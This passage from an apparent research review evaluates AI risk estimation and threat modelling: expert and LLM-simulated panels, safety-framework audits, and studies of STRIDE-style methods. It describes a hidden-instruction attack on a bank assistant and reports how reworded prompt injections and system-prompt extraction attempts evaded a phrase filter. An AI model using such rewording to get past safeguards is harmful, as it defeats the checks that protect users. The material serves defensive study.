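These results don't fit the inputs. Five events at the highest loss would cost CHF 2.5 million, but the simulation gave a one-in-five chance of losing more than CHF 2.67 million. A Poisson distribution with a 90% chance of five events or fewer has a mean of about 3.2, and a log-normal loss with the stated range averages about CHF 250,000. The expected loss over ten years is therefore roughly CHF 0.8 million, less than half the tool's figure. The pessimistic figures for the other two risks, data protection fines and a legal dispute, also exceed the highest number of events times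 the highest loss. Perhaps the software fitted the number of events wrongly, or the published inputs aren't the ones it used.

Running 100,000 simulations makes the arithmetic more precise but adds no information about the risks. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on AI risks to prove the estimates correct. The selection of risks was also narrow. The company treated confidentiality as its main concern because an adviser would check every letter, so the total leaves out the cost of mistakes the adviser misses.

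### Two panels on AI-enabled cybercrime

Most recent work that uses expert panels to estimate AI risk concerns criminals who use AI as a tool, not attacks on AI systems. The methods would be much the same for the bank.

In a pilot study published in March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without a model. The experts then looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a test of AI models' security skills. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest its model could solve.

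The researchers invited twenty people, eleven accepted and nine took part in a two-hour online workshop. Two left early, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the hardest exercise therefore came from five people in two discussion groups:

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | A | 70% | 70% |
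| 4 | A | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | B | 37% | 38% |
| 7 | B | 38% | 38% |

The overall average is 58%, a figure nobody in either group would have accepted. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy puzzles and real malware development was messier. The reasons for the disagreement are more useful than the average, because researchers could settle part of the dispute by measuring how much a model helps people with a realistic task.

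Some of the spread came from unclear wording. The experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise once or every time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later paper from the same research programme, settles the last question by requiring the model to succeed more than nine times in ten.

The larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues followed in December 2025. It covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and combines four factors:

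Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers approached 43 specialists and recruited nine, who used the IDEA protocol to assess one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The full model for this scenario required each specialist to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates in total. The researchers reduced the work by not asking about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

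The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about these quantities grew with the model's assumed capability. Murray and colleagues note that probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may partly explain the difference. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

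The researchers had no test questions, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. A higher correlation indicates that an expert took the disagreement into account, but an expert who gave a narrow range far from the average might still be the only one who is right.

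The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They chose the nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past, so even perfect estimates would not identify new threats. They say that a completely new AI threat would need a different kind of method.

### Language models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with people. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower.

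Differences between human and simulated experts' estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If a simulated expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each half the human estimates, the expected harm would be an eighth as large. In the full model, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with human answers as with simulated ones.

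Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot study with panels of five simulated experts. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 percentage points of human group A on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. The panel's agreement with group A is weak evidence of accuracy, because group B disagreed and nobody knows which group was right.

A better test is to ask simulated experts questions whose answers researchers can check. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. They did far worse when the names of the agents and benchmarks were removed. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39%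 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so their best guesses were more reliable than their stated uncertainty. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting how many criminals will attack a bank.

Five simulated experts that run on one model share all of its training, even if they have different job titles. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Anyone who judged the uncertainty from the final spread within one panel would have been far too confident.

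Using several base models and keeping the first-round answers is only a partial remedy, because different models share much of their training data.

Simulated panels make it easy to fix a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave both the share of victims who paid (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product, $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. But they looked for the ambiguity because the simulated answers differed from the human ones, and a similar ambiguity could go unnoticed where the answers happened to agree.

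### Anchoring, dominant voices and missing disciplines

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it. In the December study, one specialist reviewed each completed model of the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues warn that seeing the finished figures may have influenced the reviewers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them. This would cost more, and they haven't tested it.

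The order of questions can have a similar effect. The pilot presented the exercises from easiest to hardest, and some participants said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Some increase was justified, because a model that can solve harder exercises should be more useful to criminals, but the order may also have affected the size of each step. Giving experts the exercises in different orders would show how much.

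A confident colleague can also sway a group. For the pilot's easiest exercise, one member of group B first answered 75%, while the other two said about 25%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert changed their answer to 30%. The published table gives no reason for either answer, so the discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, as IDEA intends, or the expert may have given in to the others.

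As safeguards, the pilot had experts write down their own estimates first, work in small groups, and sit apart from colleagues from their own organisation. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which IDEA discussions made answers more accurate. The pilot can't confirm this, because its questions have no known answers, but it does show the value of having two groups. For the hardest exercise, group A's estimate was 72% and group B's was 38%, and either would have looked like a consensus if there had been only one group.

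A panel can also lack knowledge that the questions require. The nine specialists in the December study all came from cybersecurity, but they had to estimate how many criminals would take up ransomware and how much damage each attack would do. Both questions are partly about crime and business, and they were among those the experts disagreed on most. Including economists or fraud investigators might have narrowed the range of estimates, though nobody has tried it.

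Changing the job titles of simulated experts doesn't seem to fill such a gap. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security personas with five identical "superforecasters", the pilot estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points on average. The bank would do better to write down what knowledge each question needs before it invites anyone. For the leaflet attack, that knowledge would include how the model treats retrieved text, how the payment tool checks requests, how fraudsters move stolen money, and what customers notice on their statements.

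### Reviewing risk models from outside

Experts who help build a risk model can improve it, but they can't then judge it independently. Murray and colleagues usually accepted their reviewers' suggested changes, so the finished models partly reflect the reviewers' views. Someone who had no part in the work is better placed to criticise it, but their criticism may come too late to change the model.

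In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues carried out an outside review of this kind, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They examined the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. These policies cover more ground than a threat model but go into less detail about any one system. The reviewers scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

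Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Experts who only estimate the likelihood of threats on a company's existing list might never raise either weakness.

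Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company could search hard for new threats without mentioning it in its policy, or promise a search and neglect it. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has identified a third of the risks.

The criteria also reflect a point of view. They come from an earlier proposal by the non-profit SaferAI, and three of the proposal's authors also worked on the review. SaferAI asks companies to state the probability and severity of the harm they will accept, so a developer that distrusts such numbers will lose marks. Because the reviewers explained every score, the developer can contest individual judgements. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, so each score applies only to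 the version reviewed.

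## Measuring whether a threat model improves security decisions

Even if the bank's threat model describes the leaflet attack perfectly, customers are no safer until somebody changes the assistant, for example by having it ask customers to confirm each new payee. An incomplete threat model that leads to this change does more good than a complete one that the developers never open. Researchers therefore have to look at what people do with the list of threats to measure its usefulness.

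### From satisfied users to fewer incidents

Researchers can look for an effect at several points, from the developers' opinions to the bank's losses. Good results at one point are only weak evidence of good results at the next.

| Measure | What the bank might see | Why the next result may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Developers call the workshop worthwhile | They may be unable to repeat the exercise without the facilitator |
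| Ease of use | Developers complete the method unaided | An easy method may produce only vague requirements |
| Better requirements | "The customer must confirm each new payee" | It may be one of 100 requirements, with no sign of which matter most |
| Better priorities | Payee confirmation goes to the top of the list | The money may go to new features instead |
| Defences adopted | The confirmation screen goes live | A hidden instruction may make the assistant misdescribe the payee |
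| Fewer incidents | Fewer wrong payments leave the bank | (Luck or poorer monitoring could also explain the fall) |

The uncertainty builds up quickly. If each result led to the next 70% of the time, satisfaction would lead to fewer incidents only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A method can also score well on one measure and poorly on another, since developers may dislike it because it makes them reopen a design they thought was finished.

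### Reports that people can read but not act on

Most evidence on usefulness comes from the top of the table. For instance, the JPMorgan Chase experts rated Auspex's threats but didn't have to use them to secure anything.

*I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now* (Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka, 2024) asked 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about two automatically generated reports on a system for vaccination records, one from the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool and one from OWASP's Threat Dragon. Participants found Microsoft's threat descriptions clear enough to start work on, but neither report helped them much with concrete decisions, partly because Microsoft's tool rated every threat "high" and Threat Dragon rated every one "medium". About three-quarters of Threat Dragon's 133 threats were generic entries that gave little more than a STRIDE category.

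The layout of the reports mattered too. Four participants failed to find Microsoft's suggested defences, which were mixed in with the threat descriptions. Six missed the more detailed threats in Threat Dragon's report because a long run of generic ones came first. Neither problem would affect a tool's precision or recall. However, the interviews averaged only 24 minutes, so they mostly captured first impressions.

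Language models can write more specific threat descriptions than conventional tools. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* contrasts a conventional tool's "User can be spoofed" with a generated threat in which an attacker fools a facial-recognition login with a photograph. Verreydt and colleagues also look for descriptions that developers can act on and that explain why a threat matters. For example, ChatGPT warned that malware could steal the stored numerical description of a user's face, and it proposed encrypting the data in a protected environment. STRIDE-GPT explained that a thief might use such data to identify the user or train a system to imitate them.

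The same tools also repeated stock advice. STRIDE-GPT listed logging login attempts as a threat, although it is a defence. A developer might still find the entry helpful, but a marker would have to reject it. Verreydt and colleagues leave open what makes users see such output as useful. Even if we knew, we could conclude little about whether those users then make better decisions.

### Counting requirements

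A requirement is closer to a decision because it tells developers what to build. *Beyond STRIDE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derived 27 requirements for AI services using STRIDE alone and 103 using eight methods combined, then checked both sets against 100 technical obligations in the EU's AI Act. The eight-method set covered 98 of the obligations. The STRIDE set covered 24 and included nothing on transparency or human oversight.

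The gap is unsurprising because STRIDE deals with security. The combined method also had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues built it around eight attributes of trustworthy AI that the Act covers. A bank subject to the Act would find the longer list helpful, but the count isn't evidence that the bank's assistant would be harder to attack.

One of the eight methods, a hazard analysis technique from safety engineering called STPA, identified cases in which an AI agent causes harm through actions it is fully authorised to take. The payment to the stranger in the leaflet attack is such a case.

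Lee and colleagues also had outside evaluators assess three deployed language models. The evaluators' judgements were 92% consistent, which suggests that different people can apply the requirements in much the same way. The team's second place among 47 entrants in a red-teaming competition is harder to interpret, because skilled attackers might have done as well without the framework.

### Assessing risk before looking for threats

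The best evidence on priorities comes from two companies in the car industry. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE. STRIDE teams rank threats at the end, whereas eSTRIDE teams first decide which assets matter most and why. They then follow those assets through the system from source to destination, skipping threat categories that don't affect the properties they care about.

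At the first company, a maker of trucks and buses, experienced security staff analysed a system that updates a truck's software through a mobile app. At the second, which develops autonomous driving, engineers with little security background analysed their own test platform. One team at each company used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE.

| | Experts, STRIDE | Experts, eSTRIDE | Novices, STRIDE | Novices, eSTRIDE |
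|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| High-priority threats the other team missed | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, with little difference in productivity. They didn't find these threats any sooner, because they first had to add information about assets to their diagrams. But the novices using STRIDE found two high-priority threats that their eSTRIDE colleagues missed.

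This approach might show the bank that text from a leaflet can influence a payment, if the team follows the payment from start to finish. But a team that ranks assets by value might leave out the leaflets because they are public marketing material, and trace the payment only from the customer's request.

Each company had only one team per method, so the teams' abilities may explain the results. If ability alone decided which team found more high-priority threats, and each team was equally likely to be the better one, the eSTRIDE teams would find more at both companies a quarter of the time. The truck maker's eSTRIDE team also had an extra member and worked for 5 hours 10 minutes, compared with 3 hours 50 minutes for the STRIDE team. Katja Tuma, who helped devise eSTRIDE, marked the reports. Company experts helped with doubtful cases, but markers who didn't know which method each team had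 used would have been better.

Measured precision also depends on how incomplete answers are counted. The truck maker's STRIDE team submitted another 15 threats that had too little detail or other faults. In a 2019 paper on that company alone, Tuma and colleagues classed these separately and reported the team's precision as 100%. In the 2021 paper they counted them as incorrect, which lowers the team's precision to 44%. At least one of the 15 concerned a high-priority threat that the eSTRIDE team had described properly. The stricter marking makes some sense if the aim is better decisions, since a developer can do little with an entry like "The phone can be hacked".

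Teams can also find serious threats without recognising that they are serious. The STRIDE teams' priorities matched the researchers' for 73% of threats at the truck maker but only 32% at the other company. The researchers lowered half of the novices' ratings. A novice team at the bank could therefore produce a sound list of threats but spend its money on the wrong ones.

### Assumptions that remove threats

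Teams also set priorities by deciding which threats to ignore. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of a single service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five.

58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts' served to exclude threats. But 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without saying what it meant for the threat model. Van Landuyt and Joosen had to work out each one's effect from the rest of the document, and in 14 cases they couldn't. A few other assumptions dismissed a threat without giving a reason.

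The bank's team may use the assumption "the insurer checks its leaflets" to rule out both hidden instructions and false product information. If the insurer later lets independent brokers upload leaflets, someone at the bank may notice that the assumption no longer holds but not know which threats to reconsider. Shostack's template for recording assumptions would help, because it includes the impact if the assumption is wrong and the name of the person following it up.

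The students had only two and a half hours, and five experts are too few to show how experts in general work. The study also didn't test whether better-documented assumptions lead to better decisions. But it does identify something a bank can easily check: whether each excluded threat has a recorded reason that somebody could later revisit.

### What happens after the workshop

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff from seven large organisations in 2022 and 2023. Most organisations had no strict process for following up on threat-modeling results. Development teams usually decided for themselves what to do, and the security team stepped in only for some severe problems. Much depended on the product owner, who sets a development team's priorities. Security teams were also working through a backlog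 of high-risk applications already in use, and some of the problems they found were almost impossible to fix.

Penetration tests, in which authorised testers attack a system, tended to turn up problems that the developers had left unresolved. The bank could use such tests to find out where its process fails. If testers get the assistant to pay a stranger, either the threat model already contained the attack and the bank failed to act on it, or the analysis missed the attack. A better catalogue might help with the second failure but not the first.

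Participants thought that raising developers' awareness of security was often more valuable than producing a polished document. Many opposed making threat modelling compulsory, and one worried that people under compliance rules would stop writing things down. If a bank rewarded teams for having few unresolved threats, teams might list fewer threats without making their systems safer.

Threat modelling had some successes, including one case where modelling done before a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack. But participants found its effectiveness hard to demonstrate, and one called its value "an article of faith". Most participants were already advocates of threat modelling, and the study included no organisation that had tried it and given it up.

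### Whether the chosen defences work

A bank that acts on every threat can still choose a defence that doesn't work. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, from June 2026, used four simple programs as stand-ins for AI applications to test which defences stop attacks in five categories of OWASP's 2025 list of language-model risks. One program had no defences, one had a filter that refused requests containing suspicious phrases, and one had usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter, the usage limits, a login check on the list of tools and a step that removed sensitive data.

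A scanner ran 17 attack templates against each program. The table shows how many signs of a vulnerability it found.

| OWASP category | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leakage of the system's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
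| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scanner sent requests so quickly that the program began rejecting all of them, which made usage limits appear to stop prompt injection. An attacker who sent a single request would have got through. If the bank relied on this table and later raised the limit for busy customers, it could expose vulnerabilities that the limit had hidden.

A second test sent 60 attack templates, and 300 rewordings of them by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, slowly enough to avoid the cap. The phrase filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) and 5 of the 100 reworded ones (5%). For attempts to extract the system's instructions, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 rewordings. The perfect score in the first test had depended on which attacks the scanner used.

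The rewording test instructed Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, so it was bound to be difficult for the filter. Real attackers can avoid those words too, so the result is still a valid warning. The paper's conclusion that usage limits withstand rewording is less informative. At the slower speed, the limits blocked none of the originals or rewordings, so rewording could not have made them less effective.

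The experiment also tested a real Gemini model behind the full set of defences. The blocking rates were the same, and the model's own safety training made no measurable contribution. But a response counted as blocked only if it contained the filter's standard refusal or an error code, so the test could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

None of these attacks arrived in a retrieved document, so the study provides little evidence about the leaflet. It does show why the bank shouldn't take the entry "prompt injection: filter installed" to mean the problem is solved. A better record would give the success rate of a set of attacks, including reworded ones, before and after the change.

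### Why so few studies count incidents

*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) came closer than any other study to measuring a reduction in incidents. The researchers introduced formal threat modelling to staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. They gave the staff an hour of training followed by individual sessions, then checked the results after 30 and 120 days. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants were regularly using what they had learned. By day 120, defences that participants had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the takeover of five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public servers.

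These are real security benefits, which most studies never measure. But the study compared participants with their own starting point, not with similar staff who had no training. Other defences might have stopped many of the 541 attempts, and the staff might have fixed the servers anyway. There seems to be no comparable field study from 2025 or 2026 that follows teams using ATLAS, MAESTRO or OWASP's AI lists and records what happens to their systems.

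A randomised trial could settle more, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of AI systems have a serious incident each year, and a good framework would reduce this to 3%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of systems needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

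The two incident rates are p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.03, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rate and power. The required sample size is 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 systems in each group. The researchers would expect about 75 incidents in one group and 45 in the other. If incidents were a tenth as common, they would need about 15,600 systems per group.

Even 1,500 systems would be enough only if their results were independent. If each team runs five systems and the results within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to 2,100. One attack could also compromise several systems built on the same language model in the same week. Running the trial for three years would cut the original 1,500 to about 520 if the yearly rates stayed constant, but by then ATLAS would have had about 36 monthly updates, and most of the systems would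 probably be using different models.

Studying existing records would be cheaper, but it could make threat modelling look more effective than it is, because careful teams are more likely to choose it. Suppose half of all teams are careful and have incidents in 2% of their systems, while the others have them in 6%. If 80% of the careful teams and 20% of the others use threat modelling, the incident rate will be 2.8% among users and 5.2% among non-users, even if threat modelling has no effect. The bias can also go the other way. Some of the Dutch organisations required threat modelling for high-risk applications, which could make it look as if threat modelling caused incidents.

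Randomising would deal with this problem but not with differences in monitoring. A team that has thought about threats may keep better logs and notice more attacks. If threat modelling cut real incidents from 5% to 3% but raised the share that teams noticed from 50% to 90%, recorded incidents would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%. Someone outside the teams would need to monitor both groups in the same way. Relying on public reports instead would add the reporting bias that affects incident databases.

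### Trials that researchers could run

A trial can be much smaller if researchers judge designs instead of waiting for incidents. They could randomly assign teams to frameworks and give every team the same plans for an AI assistant and the same limit on developers' time, say ten days. Each team would choose which defences to build within that limit. A control group with the same amount of time but no framework would show whether a framework helps at all.

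Assessors would see only the revised designs, rewritten in a standard format so that they couldn't identify the framework from a term like "elevation of privilege". They would score how well each design prevented outcomes the bank can't accept, such as a payment the customer hadn't approved. The trial would need about 25 teams per framework (2 × 7.84 / 0.8² = 24.5) to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in the scores, with the same power and error rate as before. A trial of that size would be expensive but possible, and far more informative than one with a single team per framework.

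Assessors can overlook attacks too, so it would help to build the revised designs and have a red team attack them, repeating and rewording each attack. This would expose a phrase filter that looked convincing on paper but failed against reworded attacks. It would still miss attacks that neither the assessors nor the red team thought of, and it couldn't show whether a real product owner would have paid for the defences.

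A large company could study that last point by introducing a framework to its teams in random order and comparing trained teams with those still waiting. Some teams would have to wait anyway, since security staff at the Dutch organisations didn't have time to help every team at once. Researchers could have the same outside testers attack every team's system and count the serious weaknesses still open six months later. This would be better than measuring the share of listed threats that each team had dealt with, because a team could improve that score by listing fewer threats.

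Teams on the waiting list might pick up the framework early from other developers, which would make its effect look smaller. One company's results also might not apply elsewhere. A framework that helps a bank with a strong security team might do little for a small firm where nobody has time to read the report.
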